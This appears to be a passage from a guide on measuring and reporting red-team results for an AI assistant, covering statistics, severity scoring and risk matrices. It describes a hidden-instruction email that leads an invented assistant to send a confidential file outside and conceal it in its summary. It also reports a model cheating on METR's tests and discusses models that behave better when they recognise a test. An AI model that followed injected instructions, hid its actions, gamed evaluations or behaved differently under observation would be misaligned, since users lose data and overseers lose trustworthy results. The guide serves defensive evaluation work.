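Testers can reach 200 attempts by writing 200 scenarios, or by writing 20 and running each ten times. The second method takes less work but is usually much less informative. In the extreme case, each scenario gives the same result every time, so the 200 runs contain only 20 independent results. If none of the runs succeeded, a tester who counted 200 trials would report an upper bound of 1.5%, when the correct bound for 20 trials is 13.9%.

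Real cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is a correlation that ranges here from 0, when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, to 1, when they always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 runs are worth about 36 independent ones. The margin around 14% grows from about 5 points either way to about 11.

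Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates affects score uncertainty on a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each question from a template. The standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

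The loss depends heavily on how similar the items are. On the mathematics benchmark, ρ was about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software project it was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu did not test attacks, so neither value can be copied into a red-team report, but testers can estimate ρ from an earlier campaign and widen their intervals by the square root of the design effect. On the mathematics benchmark, this correction brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to between 93% and 98%.

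The same adjustment failed for success within 16 attempts, where the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time in the most concentrated design. This matters for red teaming because developers often report success within k attempts. Estimating ρ from the campaign can also fail. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, a method that resampled whole projects had only one project to draw from, and none of its intervals contained the true score.

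More runs help when the system's behaviour varies from one run to the next. NIST describes two reasoning tests on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the first, the models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the second, they answered each question less consistently, and their scores varied less between questions. Extra questions would do more to improve the precision of the first test, and extra runs would do more for the second. A red-team report should give the number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario.

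### Ways to draw the interval

Most charts show intervals as error bars, thin lines on top of solid bars. Readers need a label to know whether the lines show standard errors or 95% intervals. For the 14% rate, a line showing one standard error either way would run from about 11.5% to 16.5%, roughly half the length of the 95% interval. Arawjo prefers 95% intervals because readers are more likely to draw overconfident conclusions from standard errors.

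Readers also compare two error bars by checking whether they overlap, but Arawjo points out that this does not settle whether the results differ. In the retest, the intervals are 9.9% to 19.5% for the old version and 5.0% to 12.6% for the new one. They overlap, yet comparing the versions goal by goal gives strong evidence of an improvement. A chart of the difference, with a point at 6 percentage points and a line from 1.9 to 10.0, would avoid the mistake.

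A dot-and-interval plot replaces each solid bar with a dot at the estimate and a line for its interval. This helps most with dangerous technical advice, which had no visible bar in the campaign chart. It now has a dot at zero and a line reaching to 8.8%, so a reader can see that the result does not rule out failures.

Experimental evidence favours a third design, the gradient plot, which shades the range around the estimate in a colour that fades towards the ends. Arawjo cites work by Correll and Gleicher in which gradient plots led people to better-calibrated judgements than bar charts with error bars. Arawjo's software draws the shading as four nested intervals. For the campaign, the darkest (68%) would run from 11.7% to 16.6% and the faintest (99%) from 8.8% to 21.5%. Arawjo leaves out the central dot, arguing that it encourages yes-or-no readings. Correll and Gleicher's finding is a good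 reason to avoid solid bars with error bars, but it doesn't establish how dots, frequency displays and written ranges compare.

A frequency display might show 200 squares with 28 coloured in. This makes the denominator hard to miss and leaves room to mark the emailed file. It shows only what happened in the sample, so the designer has to show the uncertainty separately. One option is a row of 20 dots spread mostly between 10% and 20%, each representing one chance in twenty. Placing the dots requires a Bayesian calculation, because an ordinary confidence interval doesn't assign probabilities to the true rate.

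People can copy a plain range, such as "between about 10% and 20%", into an email or a news story without losing the uncertainty. But the range doesn't show that values near the middle fit the data better than values at the ends. Writing "14%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 20%" fixes that with a few more words.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* recommends showing the full distribution of results where possible. This is useful for severity scores, which take many values, but adds less for a success rate, because each underlying result is only yes or no.

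### Uncertainty about the scoring rule

No interval around a result can show what would have happened under another scoring rule. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

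| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first interval excludes both of the other estimates. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" would know the sampling error but not that another scoring choice could raise the estimate more than twentyfold. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so it was not a neutral compromise either. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

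The invented campaign could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that in 10 of the 172 attempts marked as failures, the assistant tried to carry out the harmful action but a fault in the test environment stopped it. The success rate is 14% if these 10 attempts count as failures, 14.7% if the testers exclude them and 19% if they count as successes. The testers can publish all three rates in one line. Choosing a rule before the test would be better, but testers can't foresee every strange result.

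### Recording what was not tested

The table below shows what the testers covered, by harm category, attack type, language and tool access. Each cell gives the number of successes, the number of goals and the hours the testers spent.

| Harm category | Direct request, English, email only | Direct request, Spanish, email only | Long conversation, English, email only | Hidden instructions, English, email and files |
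|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 9 of 20 (4 h) | 2 of 10 (2 h) | 3 of 10 (10 h) | Not tested |
| Help with fraud | 4 of 20 (4 h) | 1 of 10 (2 h) | 3 of 10 (10 h) | Not tested |
| Privacy leaks | 1 of 10 (2 h) | Not tested | No failure found: 0 of 10 (10 h) | 4 of 20 (10 h) |
| Unauthorised actions | No failure found: 0 of 10 (2 h) | Not tested | Not tested | 1 of 30 (15 h) |
| Dangerous technical advice | No failure found: 0 of 30 (6 h) | No failure found: 0 of 10 (2 h) | Not tested | Not tested |

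The table makes the result of zero successes for dangerous technical advice look much less reassuring. Testers spent 8 of their 79 hours on it, less than on any other category, and used only direct requests. They did not try the long conversations that produced three successes in ten for hateful content and fraud each. The 7.2% upper bound applies to English and Spanish requests combined. For Spanish alone, zero successes in ten gives an upper bound of 26%.

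The campaign provides no upper bound for a cell marked "not tested". If a designer leaves the cell blank or enters a zero, readers may mistake it for a good result. Writing "not tested" in the cell is safer than using a symbol or a shade of grey.

Seven of the table's 20 cells are untested, and the table also omits most of the possible test conditions. Three attack types, two languages and two tool settings make 12 combinations, but the table has columns for only four. Nobody tried hidden instructions in Spanish, for instance. A table with all 12 columns would be hard to read, so the developer should list the missing combinations underneath and say which of them users could encounter. For the payroll office, a Spanish email containing hidden instructions may matter more than any result in the first column.

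Hours are a rough measure of effort. An experienced attacker may achieve more in one hour than a beginner in ten, and an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in an hour. Testers who use automation should instead give the number of attempts and the computing budget. Even a rough figure helps readers tell a serious search from a superficial one.

### What a clean result can prove

Kaur offers a way to calculate how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. The reader compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other. Finding no harm in n independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

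((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))^n

The campaign's 40 clean goals are good evidence against a common problem but almost no evidence against a rare one. Comparing rates of 10% and 5% gives a factor of about 0.12, so the odds of the higher rate fall almost ninefold. Comparing 1% with 0.5% gives a factor of about 0.82, so the odds hardly change.

An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 40 goals 67% of the time. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. It differs from the chance that an assistant that passed has a 1% failure rate, which depends on what the reader believed beforehand. To keep the probability of false certification below 5%, testers need 299 independent trials if the true failure rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The largest of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that existing suites can support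 claims about common harms but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

That conclusion follows from the arithmetic if the trials are independent. Kaur also claims, more surprisingly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. The comparison is misleading, because at these rates both results are evidence for the lower rate. A system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so even a single failure is fewer than expected at either rate.

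Kaur acknowledges this change of direction in the body of the paper but writes in the abstract only that the clean result outweighs the failure. With 520 prompts, one failure counts against the system only if the higher rate under consideration is below about 0.27%, and the clean result is the stronger evidence only if that rate is above about 0.13%. The two results therefore point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the higher rate is between those values. Whatever the rates, a reproduced failure such as the emailed file still proves that the failure can happen, however many other trials are clean.

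The formula is also easy to misuse when attackers adapt. If a tester sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the messages depend on one another. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again without shared notes. A developer who counted each message as a trial would overstate the evidence a hundredfold.

A single trial can be strong evidence if the attack procedure succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. Suppose a procedure finds a weakness in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean trial, in which it finds no weakness, then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the procedure instead finds a weakness in 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean trial lowers those odds by only a third. A high attack success rate therefore does not show that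 a procedure can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

Testers can estimate the first percentage by running the procedure on a system they know has the weakness. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that developers often have such systems but almost never publish the result. For the campaign, the developer could give the testers an early version of the assistant with its safeguards removed, without telling them which version it was. If they found dangerous advice in nine cases out of ten, their failure to find it in the finished product would be some evidence that the weakness is absent. However, a weakness created by removing safeguards may be easier to find than one that remains despite them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and no published attack procedure comes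 with measured values for both.

Finally, tests have to resemble the conditions the claim is about. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Without some reason to connect the two, a clean result on the harmful prompts sets no limit on the harm rate for real queries. The comparison doesn't show that the prompts differ from real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

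Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries for each harm category. Few people outside a technical team would read all of it, but four entries belong beside any clean result: what counts as one trial, how many trials were run, the upper bound, and the strongest claim the test can support.

### Systems that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which can make a clean result much more likely. Suppose the assistant would give dangerous advice in 10% of real attacks, but recognises 80% of test attempts and refuses those. It would then give dangerous advice in only 2% of test attempts, and its chance of a clean result on 40 goals would be about 45%, compared with 1.5% if it never recognised a test.

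The upper bound changes in the same way. If the assistant recognises 80% of the tests, the 7.2% bound must be divided by 0.2, which raises it to 36%. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no upper limit. More attempts of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure its behaviour under test more precisely. A positive control can also fail to reveal this problem if the version with the known weakness is worse at recognising tests than the finished product.

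METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still cheated openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because behaviour that obvious suggests that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, which would make a clean result harder to interpret than a bad one.

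METR argues that tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to a developer's internal systems. It values OpenAI's monitoring of models used inside the company, which revealed incidents, and OpenAI's practice of not training on the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. A developer reporting the campaign's result of zero could also say whether anyone had read the assistant's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and whether monitoring of real use had found the same behaviour. If nobody had checked, the report should list that among the things not tested.

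## Reporting individual findings to developers and grading their severity

An engineer who has to stop the assistant from emailing files to strangers needs a record of that one finding, detailed enough to reproduce the fault, trace its cause and test a fix.

### Why one transcript is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to a harmful action in one run and a harmless summary in the next. Suppose testers replay the inbox scenario 20 times, each in a fresh session, and the assistant emails the file in 6 of those runs. An engineer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries it five times still has a 17% chance. With only the original transcript, an engineer might close the report as impossible to reproduce, or make an ineffective change and conclude from the next harmless run that it worked.

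The engineer also needs the exact version and settings, because a developer can change the model, standing instructions or tools behind a product without changing its name.

The 20 repeats belong in the finding's record but not in the campaign's attack success rate. The testers chose this scenario because it had already succeeded, so adding the repeats would inflate the rate.

### A completed record

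This is how the record for the campaign's unauthorised action might look. All its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Assistant emails a confidential file to an outside address |
| System | Assistant 2.3, with the exact model version, default settings, standing instructions v12 and filters on |
| Input | User asks for a summary of the inbox, where one message contains hidden instructions (full text in a restricted attachment) |
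| Output | Assistant sends the file, then gives a normal summary that does not mention it |
| Repetitions | File sent in 6 of 20 fresh sessions |
| Conditions | English; access to email and files; outgoing email on; no approval step |
| Affected component | Model follows instructions found in email; sending tool accepts any recipient |
| Consequence | An outsider holds a confidential file that nobody can recall |
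| Severity | Critical, because the attacker could obtain any file the user can open |
| Proposed owner | Email tools team; model team for the underlying weakness |
| Retest | Version 2.4 requires approval for new recipients. File sent in 0 of 60 sessions; assistant tried to send it in 17 |

The retest row has two results because the repair changed only one of the two affected components. The approval step stopped the file from being sent out, but the model still followed the hidden instructions about as often as before. If the record were marked only "fixed", the next engineer to add a tool to the assistant would not learn this from it.

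Most readers of the record don't need the full attack input. Keeping it in a restricted attachment lets the engineers reproduce the fault without giving everyone in the company a working example.

### What makes a finding severe

Severity depends most on the kind of harm, followed by how many people it could affect, whether it can be undone and how vulnerable the people affected are. An insulting reply to one adult who was trying to provoke it is less severe than the same reply in a product for children. Wrongly archiving an email is less severe than leaking a file, because the email is easy to restore and the leak can't be undone.

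Graders have to decide whether to grade a finding by what happened in the test or by what could have happened. If the assistant had emailed out a lunch menu, the test would have done no damage, but the same weakness could expose the payroll. When an attacker can choose the target, the worst plausible outcome is the better basis for a grade.

For dangerous advice, graders also ask what the output adds to information already available. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a public scale for flaws in its AI products. Under the current version, Microsoft considers the depth of a response and the availability of the information when deciding whether to investigate harmful content. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm qualifies only if it contains information "not readily available publicly". This keeps a team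 from escalating output that only repeats an encyclopedia entry. It could also lead graders to dismiss an output that combines scattered public facts into a usable plan, so it helps that Microsoft has another category for content that greatly reduces the effort or expertise a harmful activity requires.

### Security scores and AI

Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Its current version, 4.0, has 11 base measures. Five describe how hard the attack is, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the system under attack and in systems connected to it. Because a CVSS score already includes ease of attack, a team that later combines it with likelihood may count ease of attack twice.

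CVSS can describe the emailed file as a loss of confidentiality. It has no obvious way to describe the campaign's 14 hateful outputs, since they leaked no data and didn't stop the assistant from running.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through tools. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. It starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse:

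uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as acting without human approval, access to powerful tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. M is 1 when protections are weak, 0.83 when they are partial and 0.67 when they are strong. Scores of 9 and above are Critical, 7 to 8.9 High, 4 to 6.9 Medium, and below 4 Low.

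Suppose the emailed file has a CVSS score of 7.0 and the assistant's features add up to 5.5. With a working demonstration and weak protections, the uplift is 3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.6, and the final score is 8.6, or High. If another grader rated three of the features half a point higher, the score would be 9.0, or Critical. If the first grader thought the protections were strong, the score would be 5.8, or Medium.

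OWASP's examples suggest that the method might make most findings look urgent. The ten worked examples range from Low to Critical under CVSS alone, but under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. In one, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. For an agent whose features add up to 6.5, as in that example, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more becomes High or Critical under the default settings. However, the examples illustrate serious risks, and other users' results have varied more widely. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied AIVSS to 48 threats against a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, and found that only eight were high-risk in any of the set-ups it considered.

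Engineers can still use the uplift to decide where to look. OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw when most of a score comes from the agent's features. For the emailed file, the uplift is much smaller than the CVSS score, yet limiting outgoing email is the quickest protection.

### Developers' own scales

Microsoft grades security flaws by their consequences. If hidden instructions let an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, the flaw is Critical. If the user has to click something, it is Important, one grade lower. The emailed file is harder to grade, because the user clicked on nothing suspicious but did ask for a summary. If the assistant summarised the inbox automatically every morning, the finding would clearly be Critical.

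Severity also depends on how sensitive the data are. An attack that reconstructs records from a model's training data is rated Important if the data were confidential, Moderate if they were for general business use and Low if they were public.

Microsoft does not grade the severity of harmful content, and classifies it only as in or out of scope for investigation. An outside researcher can use that classification to decide whether to send a report, but it would not help the developer rank the assistant's 14 hateful outputs.

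Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, retired in January 2025, graded responses to 1,000 prompts as "not harmful", "low harm" or "high harm", using written definitions for each topic. It ranked models by high-harm responses alone and showed the total of low-harm and high-harm responses alongside. This kept many minor lapses from deciding the ranking. However, under the definitions, responses on some topics, including conspiracy theories and graphic violence, could never count as high harm, so even an unusually dangerous conspiracy theory could not have affected a model's position.

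### How far graders disagree

Experts can disagree badly about severity even when they share a scale. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scale and discussing their differences. They still agreed on the severity of potential harm only about as much as chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.001, where 1 is perfect agreement).

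That figure may exaggerate the problem. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, and alpha tends to be low when most items receive similar ratings, even if the graders rarely differ by much. But the disagreement was partly systematic. On all eight qualities they rated, the psychiatrists differed more over responses about suicidal thoughts than over responses about ADHD.

The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about whether the AI had explained its limits. One wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another accepted responses that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, so the average of 3 matched neither one's standard.

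Disagreement is common outside medicine too. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the severity of 895 possible harms from proposed AI applications, with three raters per harm. Their average agreement on severity was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Imagined harms like these are probably harder to grade than a transcript of something that happened.

Simpler questions improve agreement between raters, but only up to a point. Reviewers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) judged whether attacks on a model had succeeded. Reducing their ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' ratings of their own attempts raised it to 0.55.

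Some studies report much higher agreement between raters. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found an alpha of 0.799 for ratings of how harmful models' responses to red-team prompts were. In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight people independently applied AIVSS to 25 of the payment threats, each rating 15. Pairs of raters arrived at the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and alpha was 0.802.

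The AIVSS result is promising but easy to overstate. The raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from those answers, so the raters never chose a band themselves. The raters also worked from prepared descriptions that specified the set-up, whereas someone grading a new finding has to work out those facts from a transcript. With only 25 threats, the 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.520 to 0.978. Agreement between raters shows that people can apply the formula consistently, but not that its bands match the real harm.

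### Settling a disagreement

Two people who did not carry out the attack should grade each finding before seeing each other's grades. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* took a similar precaution by excluding participants' ratings of responses to their own prompts.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to resolve disagreements between raters, although its raters were grading the difficulty of test questions. Three people rated each question from 0 to 5, then met to discuss any question on which their ratings differed by two points or more until they agreed. On a four-grade severity scale, a two-grade threshold would leave disagreements between High and Critical undiscussed, even though that choice may decide whether a product ships. It would be safer to discuss every finding that anyone grades Critical, and to treat it as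 Critical until the raters agree.

Discussion works best when the graders disagree about facts, such as whether the file was really confidential. If they disagree about what the product should do, as the psychiatrists did, whoever sets the product's policy has to decide. The graders can then apply a definite rule, such as "the assistant must state that it is an AI in any conversation about self-harm".

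The record should keep each grader's original grade even after the graders agree on a final one. *STAR* (2024) argues that disagreement among raters carries information, and that a majority vote can erase the judgement of people with direct experience of a harm. If two graders call an output mild and the only grader from the group it targets calls it serious, the developer should know that before accepting the majority's view.

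### Counts by severity

Suppose graders sort the campaign's 28 successes as shown in the table below. In practice they would also remove the judge's false alarms, but the table includes all 28 so that the totals match the 14% rate.

| Category | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Help with fraud | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Privacy leaks | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
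| Unauthorised actions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous technical advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All categories | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 28 |

If the developer prevents all 14 hateful outputs, the attack success rate falls from 14% to 7%, but the critical and high counts stay at 1 and 4.

A developer can avoid giving the wrong impression by publishing the number of findings at each severity level beside the rate: "Testers achieved 28 of 200 goals (14%): 1 critical, 4 high, 11 medium and 12 low." This also helps the payroll office compare products. If the rival's 9% included three critical findings, its lower rate would be a poor reason to choose it.

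Like rates, counts depend on which goals the testers pursued, so a report should give the number of goals in each category beside the count. A developer could also improve its counts by quietly downgrading findings. Outsiders can notice this more easily if the developer publishes its severity definitions and any changes to a finding's grade.

### Ranked categories or numbers

A single severity number, which many teams would prefer, can get worse even when the assistant improves. If Low is worth 1 point, Medium 2, High 3 and Critical 4, the campaign's average severity is 1.8. After the developer prevents the hateful outputs, the average rises to 2.3, because most of the findings that disappeared were minor.

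Adding up the points avoids that problem but creates another. On the same scale, preventing the hateful outputs removes 18 points and fixing the emailed file removes 4. If the four grades were instead worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, the first repair would remove 50 points and the second 1,000. The graders decided only the order of the grades, which is the same on both scales, so whoever chose the points determines which repair takes priority.

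In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for ranked categories on similar grounds. They say exact severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and cite research showing that curators of a public AI incident database often gave the same incident different severities. Ranking harms requires fewer assumptions because nobody has to say how much worse one is than another.

OWASP also tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. The advice is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with a formula that adds up ten rough ratings and reports the result to one decimal place.

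Ranked categories have drawbacks too. Findings in the same category may differ widely in severity. For example, a leaked phone number and a leaked medical history could both be rated High. Two findings may also be almost equally bad but fall on either side of a boundary. Ranked categories also provide no way to decide whether one critical finding deserves more work than 30 medium ones, a choice the developer has to make even if nobody puts numbers on it.

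Numbers are more useful when they measure something real, such as money lost, records exposed or hours needed to recover. "Critical: exposes any file the user can open, up to 12,000 employee records" gives the payroll office more information than "Critical" or "8.6" alone. Ranked categories are the better default for the overall grade, with real quantities beside them where the testers have any.

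### Triage

Triage means deciding which findings to handle first and who should handle them. Someone should first confirm that each finding is genuine and look for shared causes. The 14 hateful outputs might all come from one gap in a filter and need only one repair. The developer should record both the number of outputs and the number of underlying faults, since fixing one fault is different from fixing 14.

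The developer then addresses findings in order of severity, but can act on a critical one before fully explaining it. For example, the developer could switch off outgoing email on the first day and investigate the model afterwards. OWASP recommends that higher-risk agents receive deeper review and formal approval before release. It is also working on decision trees that turn a severity band into a recommended action for each organisation, because the same grade may call for different responses in a payroll office and a games company.

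### Telling outside suppliers

If the assistant's developer licenses its model from another company, the approval step protects this product, but other products built on the same model may still follow hidden instructions. The developer should send the supplier a separate version of the record with the exact model version, the settings, the 6-in-20 result and the shortest input that reproduces the fault. Before sending it, the developer should replace any customer data with invented data and agree on who else may see the report. The supplier also needs to know about the approval step, or it may test the repaired product and fail to reproduce the fault.

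The supplier may grade the finding differently or decline to investigate it. Microsoft, for example, does not count extracting a product's standing instructions as a vulnerability. For content problems, it concentrates on finished services that are public or part of its products. Its security team cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which must go through a separate channel. A developer should check such rules before sending anything, and keep its own finding open if the supplier declines.

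### Closing a finding

A finding is ready to close when repeated runs of the original input and new variations on it no longer produce the harm, and someone other than the engineer who made the fix has checked the result. The number of runs matters because even 60 clean sessions are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

By that standard, the developer could close the part of the emailed-file finding that concerns the sending tool once testers have tried new variations. The part about the model should stay open, because the assistant still tried to send the file in 17 of 60 sessions and a hurried user might approve the request. If the developer accepts that risk, the record should say who made the decision and why.

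OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a developer adds tools, models, memory or connections to other systems. If the assistant is later able to share files by link, the developer should reopen the finding, because a shared link would bypass the approval step for email.

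## Building a risk matrix, and the errors it introduces

A severity grade shows how bad a leak of the payroll file would be, but not how often the payroll office should expect one. A risk matrix is a grid that places each risk by likelihood and severity band. It reflects the EU AI Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adopts.

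### Building the grid

Suppose the payroll office wants to know which of the assistant's risks to deal with before adopting it. It first defines each risk as a harmful event within a stated period. "An outsider obtains the payroll file through the assistant within a year" is specific enough to estimate, whereas "hidden instructions in email" is an attack that could lead to several harms or none.

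The office then sets numerical bands for both axes, so that two people who disagree about what "unlikely" means can still choose the same row. Each cell's score is its likelihood band number multiplied by its loss band number.

| Likelihood in a year | 1: under $10,000 | 2: $10,000–100,000 | 3: $100,000–1m | 4: $1–10m | 5: over $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 25% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
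| 4: 5–25% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 1–5% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 0.2–1% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 0.2% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Next, the office estimates the likelihood and loss of each risk and places the risk in a cell of the matrix. The estimates below are invented, like the campaign. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by loss.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
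|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains the payroll file | 4.9% | $9m | 3 × 4 = 12 | $441,000 |
| An employee forges invoices with the assistant's help | 5.1% | $1.1m | 4 × 4 = 16 | $56,100 |
| The assistant reveals private data to other staff | 3.6% | $500,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $18,000 |
| Hateful output leads to a staff complaint | 0.7% | $50,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $350 |

Dangerous technical advice is missing from the matrix because the campaign gave only an upper bound on its success rate. The office should list that risk as "not estimated" rather than put it in the bottom row.

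Finally, suppose the office sets priorities by colouring scores of 15 or more red (fix before use), 8 to 12 yellow (reduce if practical) and 6 or less green (accept and monitor). Forged invoices are then the only red risk. The leaked payroll file is yellow, although it accounts for about 86% of the total expected loss.

Other organisations would draw the colour boundaries elsewhere. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a study of 99 healthcare providers in England that all used five-by-five matrices and multiplied the band numbers in this way. The providers assigned different colours to the scores, which resulted in 28 versions of the matrix.

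### Why a success rate is not a likelihood

The 4.9% for the payroll file cannot come straight from the campaign's attack success rate, which applies only once someone attacks. To estimate how often harm will occur, the office needs two more numbers:

harm frequency = attempts per year × success rate × chance that a success leads to harm

Testers achieved 1 of 40 goals for unauthorised actions, or 2.5%. Suppose the office expects four emails with hidden instructions a year, and half of the successful ones would expose the payroll file. That gives 4 × 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.05 leaks a year. If leaks occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%.

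Hateful content has a success rate of 35%, fourteen times the leak's. But suppose employees try to provoke it only twice a year, and one hateful output in a hundred leads to a complaint. The frequency is then 2 × 0.35 × 0.01, or 0.007 a year, about a seventh of the leak's frequency. If the office had used the success rates as likelihoods, it would have put hateful content in the top row and the leak two rows below.

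The number of attempts depends on where the assistant is used. If a public version received 100,000 emails with hidden instructions a year, the same 2.5% rate would mean 2,500 leaks. The matrix cannot show this difference because its top row covers everything from one leak every few years to thousands a year.

A red-team campaign measures only the success rate. The office might estimate the number of attempts from its mail filters and past incidents, and judge the chance of harm by what an attacker could do with the stolen material. It has to count attempts the way the testers did. If the developer reports success within ten attempts, the office should multiply that rate by the number of ten-attempt attacks, not by the number of messages. The factors can also affect one another, since more attackers will try a trick once they learn it works.

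Uncertainty about the success rate alone could put the risk in any of three rows, with scores from 8 to 16. The 95% interval around 2.5% runs from 0.4% to 12.9%. With the other two factors held fixed, the chance of a leak could therefore be anywhere from just under 1% to about 23% a year.

A developer that can't estimate the number of attempts can use a matrix that pairs severity with a system's vulnerability instead of likelihood, as Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. A success rate would fit on the vulnerability axis, as long as the label reads "share of attack goals achieved" and nobody uses the result as a probability of harm.

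### Very different risks in one cell

Range compression means giving the same rating to risks of very different size. In the office's matrix, the cell for a 5–25% probability and a $1–10m loss includes expected losses from $50,000 (5% of $1m) to $2.5m (25% of $10m). All of them score 16, despite the 50-fold range.

The problem is worse in the open-ended bands. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises work by the petroleum engineers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example in which "catastrophic" means any loss above $20m. A $20m loss would get the same rating as a $50bn loss, which is roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout. Wolters Kluwer points out a similar problem in an aviation safety table, where one or two deaths can only go in the same category as mass casualties and the total loss of an aircraft.

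Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. The leaked file scores 12 and the forged invoices score 16, but the expected loss from the leak is about eight times larger. The invoices score higher because their 5.1% likelihood puts them one row above the leak, at 4.9%, while the losses of $1.1m for the invoices and $9m for the leak fall in the same column.

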